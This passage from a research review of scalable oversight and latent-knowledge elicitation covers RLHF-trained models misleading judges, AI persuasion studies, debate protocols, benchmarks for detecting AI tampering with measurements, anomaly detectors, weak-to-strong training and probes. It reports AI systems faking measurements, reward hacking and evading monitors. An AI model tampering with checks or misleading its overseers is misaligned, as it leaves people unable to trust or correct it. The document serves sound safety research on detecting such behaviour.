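Later work raises doubts about why the trained models were so misleading. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code for the passage task and found that it cut the stories so short during training that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model was not given the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but not for being right. The 2024 study's first author told them that human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either, but Chandna and colleagues reply that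 those judges had other aids.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* then reports a rerun of the version with general ratings, using full stories, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the shortened stories and the rest of the newer setup, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original effect therefore seems to have depended on more than the missing text. The paper also reports that shortened text affected roughly a third of the problems in the programming task.

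Results from Chandna and colleagues weaken the claim that ordinary RLHF caused the problem. The researchers did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two versions, however, and they accept that training on human approval can reward a model for misleading people. The evaluators' mistakes are still evidence that one source of persuasive answers can mislead most of a group, even when everyone is trying hard.

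### Persuasion by AI systems

Current models are much better persuaders than the small ones in the 2024 study. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a June preprint since revised, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, talked with a human or AI persuader, and then rated it again. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters did, although the debaters had helped choose the topics, had prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. Debaters who returned for two four-hour practice sessions with the AI that had beaten them still trailed it by 4.1 points afterward.

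The advantage disappeared when the AI had to write messages about as long as the debaters' and wait about as long before replying. Without those limits, its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under the limits. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted the change in attitude better than the number of accurate claims did.

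Participants could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. This is more worrying for a judge than a change in political attitude, which may have come from hearing a good argument. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Their feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones.

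Asking more people wouldn't remove an effect like this, because the measured effect is a shift in the average, which a larger sample only measures more precisely. A panel might still help if each message persuaded only the person it was written for. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting evidence on this. One study found tailored messages significantly more persuasive, while another found that tailoring had only small effects and factual detail had larger ones. If messages persuade mainly through factual detail, the same message can mislead many judges at once.

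Time away from the persuader did help. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. These effects faded, unlike those of an advertisement whose influence grows for five years. But each participant had only brief contact with the persuaders, and the study didn't test the effect of talking to a persuasive system every day, as overseers working with AI assistants might.

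### Protocols that allow for shared error

Human judges have sometimes done well in experiments on overseeing AI. In a reanalysis of earlier work, *Confirmation bias* finds that they probably succeeded partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues expect similar trouble when AI systems do alignment research. Much of that research has no clear criteria for success, and human judgement of it is systematically flawed, so serious errors could go undetected. A post about the paper, with the same title, adds that debate may not solve this because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence, such as ten findings that all depend on one false assumption and so provide little more evidence than one.

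The UK AISI post proposes a debate that allows for some shared errors. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of the questions in some known range, though nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may rewrite the human's answers to up to a fraction ε of the questions. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive any such set of errors.

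People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but skilled debaters could steer the debate towards that 1%. The error rate, ε, is also hard to estimate when nobody has the correct answers. One suggestion in the discussion under *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* is to compare ordinary judges with larger, more expert teams that have more time. That would reveal the errors that the better teams avoid, but not those they share with ordinary judges.

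A commenter there also argues that the answers that matter to a particular question may be a tiny share of all possible answers, so Bob could rewrite every one of them. In the vault, the human judgements about a single plan might easily fit within ε, and Alice could then never establish that the diamond was safe. People would be right to reject the plan that uses the tiny machines, but they would also have to reject every honest plan.

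## Experiments in which measurements are tampered with

Researchers have tested ideas close to the sensor proposals on language models. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes an early test. It covers cases where several measurements are used to judge an outcome and tampering can make all of them look good. The researchers tested whether a detector could use a model's internal state to tell real successes from faked ones without learning from labelled examples of fakes.

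### The benchmark

Each example consists of a text describing a situation, several yes-or-no measurements and the true answer about whether an outcome has occurred. An example whose measurements are all positive is a real positive if the outcome has occurred and a fake positive if it has not.

A trusted set contains only simple situations, in which every measurement is correct. An untrusted set contains harder ones, including fake positives. Detectors may learn from the untrusted measurements but not from the true answers, which the researchers keep for scoring. Developers could end up with data like this if they understood an AI system while it imitated people but could no longer follow its behaviour after reinforcement learning.

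There are four datasets:

- Diamond in a vault: short Python programs change a list that starts with a diamond in it. Three measurements check the greatest shine in the list, the greatest hardness and the list's printed description. In one fake positive, the program adds a rock as hard as a diamond, rewrites the other two checks and removes the diamond.
- Generated stories: the language model GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI that has to reach a profit target. The measurements are GPT-4's predictions of what an auditor would find on the bank's website, in a call to the bank and in the transaction records. GPT-4 also supplied the "true" answers.
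- Text properties: a model rewrites a text according to a list of conditions, and the question is whether the last condition holds. If it does, the model adds positive emotions, predictions and a reference to a film, which the measurements look for. Other conditions can lead to similar additions.
- Function correctness: the question is whether a program is right, and the measurements are its test results. For example, a function that should add two numbers but doubles the first one passes the tests 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

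The diamond dataset has 5,000 trusted training examples and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted examples, 8,000 are real positives, 2,000 are fake positives, 7,000 have only negative measurements, and 3,000 have measurements that disagree.

The metric is the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen real positive scores higher than a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

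### How the detectors work

Roger and colleagues first train a language model to predict the measurements, which makes it the predictor. Most of their detectors are probes, small classifiers that read the predictor's internal state. The method that did best on most of the datasets, probing for evidence of tampering, works like this:

1. Train the predictor on the measurements from both sets, then freeze it.
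2. Collect the trusted examples, along with the untrusted examples whose measurements disagree.
3. Train a probe to tell these two groups apart.
4. Apply the probe to untrusted examples with only positive measurements, and treat those that resemble the disagreeing group as fakes.

Failed tampering may leave evidence. If someone hacks only one of two cameras, the pictures contradict each other. A predictor may represent this failed attempt in much the same way as a successful hack of both cameras, so a probe trained to detect failed attempts may also detect tampering that the pictures don't reveal.

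Another method, dirtiness probing, trains a probe to separate trusted positives from untrusted ones, in the hope that fakes look stranger than real successes. A third removes the information about whether all the measurements are positive before training a probe on the trusted set. If z is the internal state and n is a vector of length 1 pointing from the average state for untrusted negatives to the average for untrusted positives, the probe sees

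z′ = z − (z · n)n.

A fourth method, exclusion fine-tuning, retrains the whole model to predict each measurement and whether all of them are positive. It omits the second prediction for untrusted examples whose measurements are all positive, so training does less to link signs of tampering with a "yes".

Roger and colleagues compare these methods with two simple baselines. The first trains a model on the trusted set alone, much like the obvious way of training a reporter on cases that people understand. The second uses the probability the predictor assigns to every measurement being positive, which is close to simulating someone who believes the instruments. They use a probe trained on the true answers as an upper bound on performance.

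### How well they worked

| Dataset | Predictor's AUROC for "all measurements positive" | Detectors compared with the baselines | Detectors compared with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | 0.93 | Four methods did much better | Some gap remained |
| Generated stories | 0.91 | Three did better; exclusion fine-tuning did poorly | Far below a nearly perfect ceiling |
| Text properties | 0.75 | Probing for evidence of tampering did notably better | Well below |
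| Function correctness | 0.80 | None did significantly better | Far below |

On the diamond dataset, probing for evidence of tampering scored 0.93, dirtiness probing 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. Roger and colleagues say in their summary of this dataset that four methods came close to the ceiling, but in their discussion of the results they say that none did. A companion post, *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, states more cautiously that no method reliably matched training on the true answers.

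A detector with a score of 0.93 can still make many mistakes. Suppose its scores for real and fake positives follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that lets 5% of the fakes through would then reject about 33% of the real successes. In the earlier example with a camera and a scale, 900 safe plans and 20 thefts left every reading normal. At this threshold, the detector would catch 19 of those thefts but also reject about 300 of the safe plans.

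The developers would need to set such a threshold without knowing which examples were fake. Roger and colleagues tried this on the diamond data. They fitted two bell curves to the unlabelled scores and aimed to miss 5% of the fakes. The two best detectors missed 3.8% and 3.5%.

The result on the stories was more worrying. Probes trained on the trusted set, where every label was correct, scored well below 0.5, so they usually rated a fake success above a real one. This shows that probes trained on perfect labels for easy cases can generalise in the wrong direction, but it doesn't show that they had learned to simulate a human. A probe that tracked only the measurements would have scored about 0.5, because every measurement is positive in both real and fake successes. Some other feature must have made the fakes look more like the trusted successes.

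Disagreement between measurements is also less informative in the two datasets where the detectors did worst. A program can pass one test and fail another because it has a bug, and a rewritten text can lack a film reference by chance. Roger and colleagues don't know whether their methods failed because the methods have real weaknesses or because these datasets are poor imitations of tampering.

### What the scores leave open

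A probe with a high score may have found signs of suspicious code rather than the predictor's representation of the diamond. When Roger and colleagues replaced the programming words and symbols with arbitrary letters, the detectors' scores hardly changed. The researchers take this as a hint that the models mostly found patterns that didn't depend on what they had learned about code in earlier training.

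The test set also can't show whether a detector tracks the diamond or the tampering. A program can leave the diamond in place but also rig a check so that it would come out positive even if the diamond were gone. Such cases made up half of the generated data. Roger and colleagues kept them for training but removed them from the test set, because they reasoned that developers could use either a diamond detector or a tampering detector to stop an AI from rigging its measurements. That makes sense for preventing tampering, but a reporter has to answer the question people asked, and in these cases the right answer is that the diamond is there.

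The difference also matters when someone other than the AI does the tampering. Suppose a thief tries to fake the cameras and the AI stops him. If the AI had defended the cameras poorly, one could have shown a diamond and another an empty room. A detector that looks for plans that would produce contradictory readings if they failed could therefore flag an honest defence as tampering.

The detectors did about as well on kinds of action missing from their training data, which suggests that they had learned more than how to recognize the specific kinds they were trained on. But a fixed set of templates generated those actions, so no AI had chosen them to escape detection. Roger and colleagues expect their simple methods to fail seriously in some important cases of real tampering.

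### Looking for unusual reasons

A detector might not need a concept of a diamond if it can identify normal readings that have unusual causes. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies this idea, called mechanistic anomaly detection, to the vault.

Roger and colleagues describe how this might work with an imaginary robot that understands the predictor's computations on trusted examples but knows nothing else. The robot follows the computation behind a positive forecast for the first sensor, then guesses what the other sensors will show. If the computation goes through the step that usually represents the diamond, the robot expects the other readings to be positive too. If the computation reaches a positive forecast in an unfamiliar way, the robot has no reason to expect anything about the other readings, so their agreement is suspicious.

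This would avoid having to translate the predictor's concepts, but it needs a way to decide which differences matter. If the vault stops a thief with a machine it has never used before, the diamond also stays safe for an unfamiliar reason. According to Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, the related theory has a more basic immediate goal: to predict properties of a network's outputs by reasoning about the network, with a guarantee that the predictions are at least as accurate as estimates from running it on samples.

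Experiments so far use simpler statistical tests. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) trained two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer differently depending on a name in the prompt. The model should answer as well as it can when the name comes from an "Alice" group, and use an unreliable rule of thumb, which is sometimes right, when it comes from a "Bob" group. Detectors learned from easy Alice questions and then had to pick out the Bob cases among harder questions with new names.

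One of the simplest detectors measures how far a new internal state x lies from the states it saw in training. If μ is the average of those states and Σ describes how they vary together, the distance is

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a shift as large if it goes in a direction where the training states hardly vary. It gave an average AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. A method that also used the unlabelled test cases as a group reached 0.936 and 0.791.

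The averages hide large differences between tasks. The figures below are averages over many detectors:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 |

Llama had learned to behave differently for the two groups on both the population and sentiment questions, so the poor scores there aren't simply due to a lack of unusual behaviour. The population result is harder to interpret because the correct answers to the easy and hard questions had opposite labels. Both models are small and old by 2026 standards, and two are too few to show whether detection gets harder as models improve.

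An earlier version of the experiment had looked much better, with an average AUROC of 0.95 in EleutherAI's *MAD research update*. But every normal prompt in that version contained the name Alice, so a detector could succeed by checking whether the name was missing. With the larger set of names, detection on Mistral got worse or stayed the same on all but one task.

EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* also tested methods that estimated how much each part of the network contributed to an answer and checked those contributions for unusual patterns. None of these methods consistently beat detectors that used only the network's internal states. A later EleutherAI post, *MAD research update 2*, found that performance depended largely on how far apart the average Alice and Bob states were.

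The detectors also flagged Bob cases where Bob's rule gave the same answer as Alice's. On those cases, the Mahalanobis detector for Mistral scored 0.828, compared with 0.790 where the answers differed. It was therefore detecting a different way of answering, or some other difference between the prompts, rather than wrong answers. People might be able to use it to decide which plans to examine more closely, but not to determine whether the diamond is gone.

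Other work has found useful signals inside models. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reports that when models exploited flaws in how they were scored, a monitor could often detect this from their internal activity before any text appeared, even when the text turned out to look harmless. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) cites a group of anomaly detectors that identified harmful cases with 96% accuracy, but also attacks that evaded one kind of monitor up to 89.2% of the time. It concludes that no single method is robust enough against deception that adapts to the detector.

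### Varying the number of sensors

These experiments test whether a model's internal state can be used to tell real readings from faked ones, or normal ways of answering from unusual ones. None trains a reporter on what people would conclude with more sensors. Roger and colleagues left labelled tampering out of their trusted set, partly because labelling it would require a further measurement and they wanted methods that would work even if tampering could fool that measurement too. *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* connects their problem to training a strong model on a weaker one's labels, which is closer to what the sensor proposals involve.

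A direct test could extend the diamond dataset to eight sensors:

1. Train one predictor to forecast all eight sensors, then freeze it.
2. Choose k of the sensors, and label each training plan as someone who saw only those would: "safe" if all k readings look normal, and "gone" otherwise.
3. Train a reporter to give these labels from the predictor's internal state.
4. Test it on thefts that defeat all eight sensors but that the predictor demonstrably represents.
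5. Repeat with different values of k and different choices of sensors.

The fourth step needs a separate check. Researchers could train a linear probe on the true answers, which must never reach the reporter, and keep only the test thefts that the probe identifies correctly. The predictor should stay frozen because, as Roger and colleagues point out, retraining the whole network could create a representation that wasn't there before. Altering the part of the state that the probe reads would also help, by showing whether the predictor's forecasts change as they should if the diamond were there.

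The test also needs the cases that Roger and colleagues removed, in which the diamond is safe but the sensors have been tampered with. Without them, a reporter that flags any tampering would look like a translator.

| Reporter | Theft that defeats all eight sensors | Diamond safe, all eight sensors rigged to look normal |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator of a person with any number of the sensors | "safe" | "safe" |
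| Tampering detector | "gone" | "gone" |
| Direct translator | "gone" | "safe" |

If the reporter kept answering "safe" in both columns as k increased, while catching more of the ordinary thefts, the extra sensors would only be producing a better human simulator. If its answers moved towards the translator's, training on better-informed labels would be doing more than improving the simulator, at least for this predictor. The number of "gone" labels should be the same for every k, because otherwise the reporter might improve simply from seeing more examples of theft.

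There is some reason to expect a change at a particular k. Suppose there are 100,000 training plans, including 10,000 thefts, and each sensor independently misses one theft in five. If the predictor recognises every theft, the translator disagrees with these labels:

| Sensors used for the labels | Thefts wrongly labelled "safe" | Share of all training labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 2% |
| 2 | 400 | 0.4% |
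| 3 | 80 | 0.08% |
| 4 | 16 | 0.016% |

As before, a penalty on the reporter's complexity or running time favours the translator only if λ(K_S − K_T) is greater than ε, the share of wrong labels. Adding sensors reduces ε and may also increase K_S, the simulator's complexity or running time, because the simulator has more readings to forecast. If K_T is at all smaller than K_S, training might switch to the translator once k is large enough. But if K_S stays smaller than K_T, even perfect labels won't produce a switch.

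Researchers could check this explanation by rerunning the experiment without the wrongly labelled thefts. If the translator then appeared at a lower k, the labelling errors had been making it harder to learn. If training still produced the simulator at every k, the main obstacle to getting a translator would be the training method's bias toward simulators.

Finally, a planner could search for plans that each reporter labels "safe". Roger and colleagues likewise propose testing detectors against an AI that has an incentive to tamper. If the planner found thefts that the reporter missed but the probe trained on true answers detected, the reporter would be omitting information that the predictor represents.

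## Experiments in which the labels come from a fallible judge

Labels can be wrong because of tampered instruments or mistaken judges. If researchers know the right answers, they can check whether a model trained on a fallible judge's labels repeats the judge's mistakes. They can also look inside the model to see whether it represents a better answer than the one it gives.

### A weak judge and a strong student

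Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a small language model in the place of the human judge. For each task, the OpenAI researchers prepared three models:

1. The judge is a small model fine-tuned (trained further) on correct answers. Its predictions on new questions become the labels.
2. The student is a larger model fine-tuned on the judge's labels.
3. The ceiling is another copy of the larger model, fine-tuned on correct answers. Its score stands for what the larger model can do on the task.

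The labels never reward the student for being right where the judge is wrong. If the student still scores higher than the judge, Burns and colleagues call this weak-to-strong generalization, and they measure it by the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the judge's score. Two invented cases show how the measure behaves when the judge gets better:

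| | Judge | Student | Ceiling | Student's gain over the judge | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge | 60% | 75% | 90% | 15 points | 50% |
| Better judge | 80% | 84% | 90% | 4 points | 40% |

The better judge raised the student's accuracy from 75% to 84%, but the student outperformed it by a smaller margin. The better judge is therefore preferable for someone who only wants correct answers, while the result with the weaker judge gives more evidence that the student uses knowledge its judge lacks. Extra sensors and AI assistants improve the judge, so a rise in accuracy after adding them doesn't show that the student has started to report what it knows. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) addresses the related problem of choosing weak supervisors by what the student inherits from them.

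Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. With plain training on the judge's labels, students nearly always beat their judges, but how much they gained depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Performance gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | More than 20% even with very weak judges, often more than 50% for the largest students |
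| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest judges, but sometimes above 40% when judge and student were close in size |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% |

The last task is the closest to ordinary training on human approval, and it went worst.

On the language questions, Burns and colleagues also tried a "confidence loss", which rewards the student for keeping its own answer even when the label contradicts it. With the smallest judge and the largest student, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped little or did harm in some other settings, such as when the judge and student were similar in size.

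### Which mistakes the student copies

The gap recovered doesn't measure how many of the judge's mistakes the student has learned. In the first invented case, the judge gets 40 of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong, and a student that scores 75 recovers 50% of the gap. That student might match all 60 of the judge's correct answers, fix 15 of the mistakes and repeat the other 25, or it might match only 45 of the correct answers, fix 30 of the mistakes and repeat 10.

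The first student agrees with the judge on 85 questions and the second on 55, so agreement distinguishes them. Agreement alone can also reveal copying. The judge's correct answers can account for at most 60 agreements, so a student that agrees more than 60 times must share some of the judge's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that with plain training, students' agreement with their judges was often noticeably higher than the judges' accuracy.

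The copying got worse during training. When a much larger student learned from a small judge to predict people's preferences, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the share of the gap recovered by about 5 percentage points on that task and about 15 on the language questions, but finding that moment requires the correct answers. Burns and colleagues expect that plain training on unlimited data would end in perfect imitation and recover none of the gap. This agrees with the earlier argument that mistaken labels, however rare, give the simulator a lower loss than the translator.

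Larger students repeated fewer of their judge's mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suspected that one model's errors are hard for another model to fit, so they varied the kind of error while keeping the judge's accuracy the same. In one test, the judge used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could copy it exactly. The student then did hardly better than the judge. When the researchers replaced those mistakes with random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When the labels contained both kinds of mistake, the student ignored the random ones but repeated the ones it could predict.

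Their most extreme test made imitation trivial by adding the judge's verdict to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" or the same with "incorrect". The average share of the gap recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2%. With the confidence loss, it fell from around 80% to 4.6%.

This test matters for ELK because a model trained on large amounts of human writing may predict human judgements almost as easily as if they were printed in the question. Burns and colleagues identify the human simulator as the danger, and warn that their main results may be too optimistic because their student models had never learned to imitate small models.

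A student that is right where its judge is wrong isn't simulating that judge, but these experiments don't by themselves show that it is a translator. It may still be a better human simulator, because the text it was first trained on contains many correct answers written by well-informed people. Burns and colleagues also raise this possibility, and they report one experiment that largely avoids it, in which an old image classifier, AlexNet, labelled pictures for two newer models whose original training had used no labels.

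| Student | Judge | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Neither student had read anything that people wrote, so a simulated expert can't explain the improvement. For the same reason, the result says little about a student that predicts people well. (The stronger student also gained more points while recovering less of its gap, which is another reason not to read the percentage alone.)

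All these comparisons depend on known answers. The researchers needed the answers to train the ceiling model and score the student. They also checked their methods against the answers many times during development, although they held back their largest model and about half the language tasks from these checks.

### Why a student beats its judge

Later work has tried to explain the effect mathematically. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes one line of theory in which the student improves on the judge because it is unable to fit the judge's mistakes. In another, the gain depends on the misfit, which measures how far the student's predictions differ from the judge's labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives the general form of these results as

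student's error ≤ judge's error − (misfit − ε),

where ε is a remainder term. If the judge's error is 0.20, the misfit 0.08 and ε 0.02, the student's error is at most 0.14. A student that copies the judge exactly has a misfit of zero, so the inequality promises no improvement.

Developers could measure the misfit without knowing any correct answers, which makes it attractive for cases that people can't judge. But the inequality holds only under each theory's assumptions, and a student can also disagree with its judge by making new mistakes. The explanation based on mistakes the student can't fit is even less reassuring for ELK, because human mistakes are often predictable and a capable model of people could fit them.

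*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the advantages that existing explanations usually give the student: more capacity, a different or heavier penalty on complicated solutions, or training that stops before it learns all the errors. It then considers whether a student with none of these advantages could still beat the judge. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that copying a weaker model directly limits the student's performance and damages abilities it already has. Its method instead trains the student to improve in the direction in which a better model differs from a worse one. Better training signals of this kind could make a student more accurate, but they don't show whether its answers come from its own view of the facts.

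Burns and colleagues trained linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's internal state. A probe trained on correct answers reached 72% accuracy on a group of language tasks when applied to the original large model. After the model had been fine-tuned on the judge's faulty labels, a new probe trained on correct answers reached 78%, clearly better than the fine-tuned model's own output. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct answers gave 82%. Training on a fallible judge's labels had therefore made correct answers easier to read from the model's internal state, even where the model didn't state them, but the researchers had to supply correct answers to train the probe.

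### Alice and Bob

Overseers will have correct answers only for the easier questions. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) tested whether probes trained on those questions still work on harder ones, where the model's output becomes unreliable.

They fine-tuned eight language models on each of twelve datasets, which gave 96 "quirky" models that answer correctly for Alice and make systematic mistakes for Bob. In the addition dataset, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he calls 25 + 31 = 66 true and 25 + 31 = 56 false. Johnston and colleagues later looked for anomalies in models of this kind.

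A probe sees the model's internal state at one layer, meaning one stage of its computation. Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, always with Alice in the prompt, and tested them on the hardest quarter with Bob in the prompt. One of the simplest probes uses the direction

w ∝ μ₁ − μ₀,

where μ₁ is the average internal state for true statements and μ₀ the average for false ones. The further a new state lies along w, the more likely the statement is to be true.

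Training such a probe involves the same ambiguity as training the reporter in the SmartVault. With Alice in the prompt, a statement is true exactly when the model will call it true, so the training data don't determine which of the two the probe learns to track. When the name changes to Bob, the model's answer can differ from the truth. Mallen and colleagues found that probes on middle layers usually kept tracking the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output.

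They therefore chose the earliest layer that scored nearly as well as the best layer on the kind of question used for training. The score is again the AUROC, here for ranking true statements above false ones. Guessing scores 0.5, and a layer qualifies if its score is at least 95% as far above 0.5 as the best layer's. If the best layer scores 0.90, the threshold is 0.88. Overseers could apply this rule without knowing any correct answers in Bob's contexts, though the researchers adopted it partly because they had seen how well middle layers did there.

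The best method used contrast pairs, two copies of each question with opposite answers attached. A probe that used both copies scored 0.79 on Bob's hard questions. Mallen and colleagues compared this with a floor of 0.53, from a probe trained on Bob's labels, and a ceiling of 0.87, from a probe trained on correct labels with Alice in the prompt. By the same formula as before, the probe recovered about 75% of the gap. When the questions didn't get harder, the best method recovered 89%.

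| Probe, trained on Alice's easy questions unless stated | Gap recovered on Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 75% |
| Difference of averages on contrast pairs | 72% |
| Difference of averages | 69% |
| Logistic regression | 68% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 60% |
| Two methods that learn without true-or-false labels | 54% each |
| The same two, trained on all questions | 15% and 36% |

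Some results were worse than the averages. On a dataset about capital cities, the floor (0.89) was close to the ceiling (0.93) because the models had hardly learned Bob's mistakes. With such a small gap to divide by, every probe got a negative score. On science questions, the best label-trained probe recovered only 43%.

The transfer to harder questions wasn't inevitable. When Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on easy chess puzzles with correct solutions, the models did no better on the hardest puzzles than before, and sometimes slightly worse. Reading out an answer a model already represents may be easier than training the model to produce one. The quirky models were also trained to give correct answers as Alice, which may have made the truth unusually easy to find inside them.

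This experiment can distinguish a translator from a simulator of Bob, because the researchers know the correct answers and can look at the questions Bob gets wrong. But Alice is always right, so a probe that tracks what she would say scores the same as one that tracks the truth, and the experiment can't distinguish a translator from a simulator of Alice. Under the counterfactual observation standard, Bob observes in poor conditions and Alice in better ones. To tell whether a probe tracks the model's view or Alice's, researchers would need questions on which Alice is wrong and the model's view is right.

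### Probes that learn someone's opinion

Some methods try to do without labels by using a property that knowledge ought to have. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), one of the two unlabelled methods in the table, looks for a probe whose answers to a question and its negation fit together. If p⁺ is the probability it gives to the copy ending in "yes" and p⁻ the probability it gives to the copy ending in "no", the loss for that question is

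[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second penalises probabilities near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01.

Many things other than knowledge have this property. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. For example, a probe can answer 1 and 0 to the two copies of a question when it contains the word "diamond", and 0 and 1 when the word is absent. Its answers are perfectly consistent and confident, but have nothing to do with whether the diamond is safe. The proof shows only that such probes exist. Which one training finds depends on the method's inductive bias.

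The Google DeepMind researchers asked a language model whether film reviews were positive or negative. They added to each review a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, whom they described as an expert everyone copied. CCS and two other unlabelled methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a simpler test, each prompt ended in either "Banana" or "Shed". The methods often learned to tell the two words apart, and their accuracy on the reviews fell to chance.

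Another test more closely resembles the vault example. The task was to pick the topic of a text. In the example answers, Alice got most topics right but always gave the wrong answer for companies, because she disliked capitalism. She gave no opinion on the final text, so a probe could match her only by following her general habit. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers about companies and the rest gave the correct ones, even though all the probes had the same training data and differed only in their random starting values. Both groups did well on other topics, so an overseer who could check only those topics couldn't have told which kind of probe they had. The researchers could, because they knew the correct answers about companies. The other two methods stayed accurate in this test.

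Farquhar and colleagues say that in the film-review test, a probe might track Alice's opinion, or it might only register whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her sentence matches the one at the end. Either way, it misses the model's own judgement of the review. They expect the problem to continue with better methods, because representing the beliefs of many groups and individuals helps a model predict internet text, and each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own.

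A probe trained on correct labels worked well in all their experiments, so their results don't show that the truth was missing from the model. Those labels included cases where Alice was wrong, which let training distinguish the truth from her opinion. If overseers had labels only for cases where she was right, a probe for the truth and a probe for her opinion would again fit equally well.

Mallen and colleagues got a more favourable result from CCS, which rarely switched to Bob's answers when they trained it on Alice's easy questions. But its performance collapsed when they trained it on all the questions, even though the main reason to have such a method is that it can learn from unlabelled data. They also used correct labels in that version to decide which end of the probe's scale meant "true".

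### Readers that answer in words

A probe answers one question, and developers have to train a new one for the next. An activation oracle is closer to the reporter in ELK, because it accepts any question in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made one by fine-tuning a copy of the model they wanted to study, which they call the target. It works as follows:

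1. Run the target on a text and record its activations, the lists of numbers that make up its internal state.
2. Give the oracle a question with a row of placeholder symbols in front of it.
3. At each placeholder, add the recorded activations to the oracle's own internal state.
4. Let the oracle write its answer.

If h is the oracle's own state at a placeholder and v is the recorded vector, the new state is

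h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖.

The added vector has the direction of v and the length of h, so activations from different places all enter at a suitable strength.

The oracle learned from about a million examples. These were questions about hidden instructions the target had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the recorded passage. Someone with the text could work out or at least guess the answer to each. The oracle might therefore learn to reconstruct the text from the activations and answer as any reader of that text would, which researchers call text inversion. In the vault example, an oracle that did this would be a human simulator.

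To rule this out, researchers can hide a fact in the target that doesn't appear in the text. Karvonen and colleagues used twenty models that another team had trained to play Taboo, each giving hints about a secret word without saying it. Their oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that also looked inside the model. In a second test, they trained targets on invented biographies of 100 people, gave the targets only a name, and asked the oracle for facts such as the person's favourite food. The oracle got about 14% right for the openly available models, compared with about 5% for an untrained reader, and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5.

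These tests can distinguish reading the target's state from reconstructing its text because the researchers, or the other team, had chosen the secrets. The scores show how often the oracle fails, and Karvonen and colleagues note that it often gives an answer even when its confidence is low. Some of the failures may have come from the targets. The models with invented biographies answered over 80% of direct questions correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts, so they may not have firmly represented those facts.

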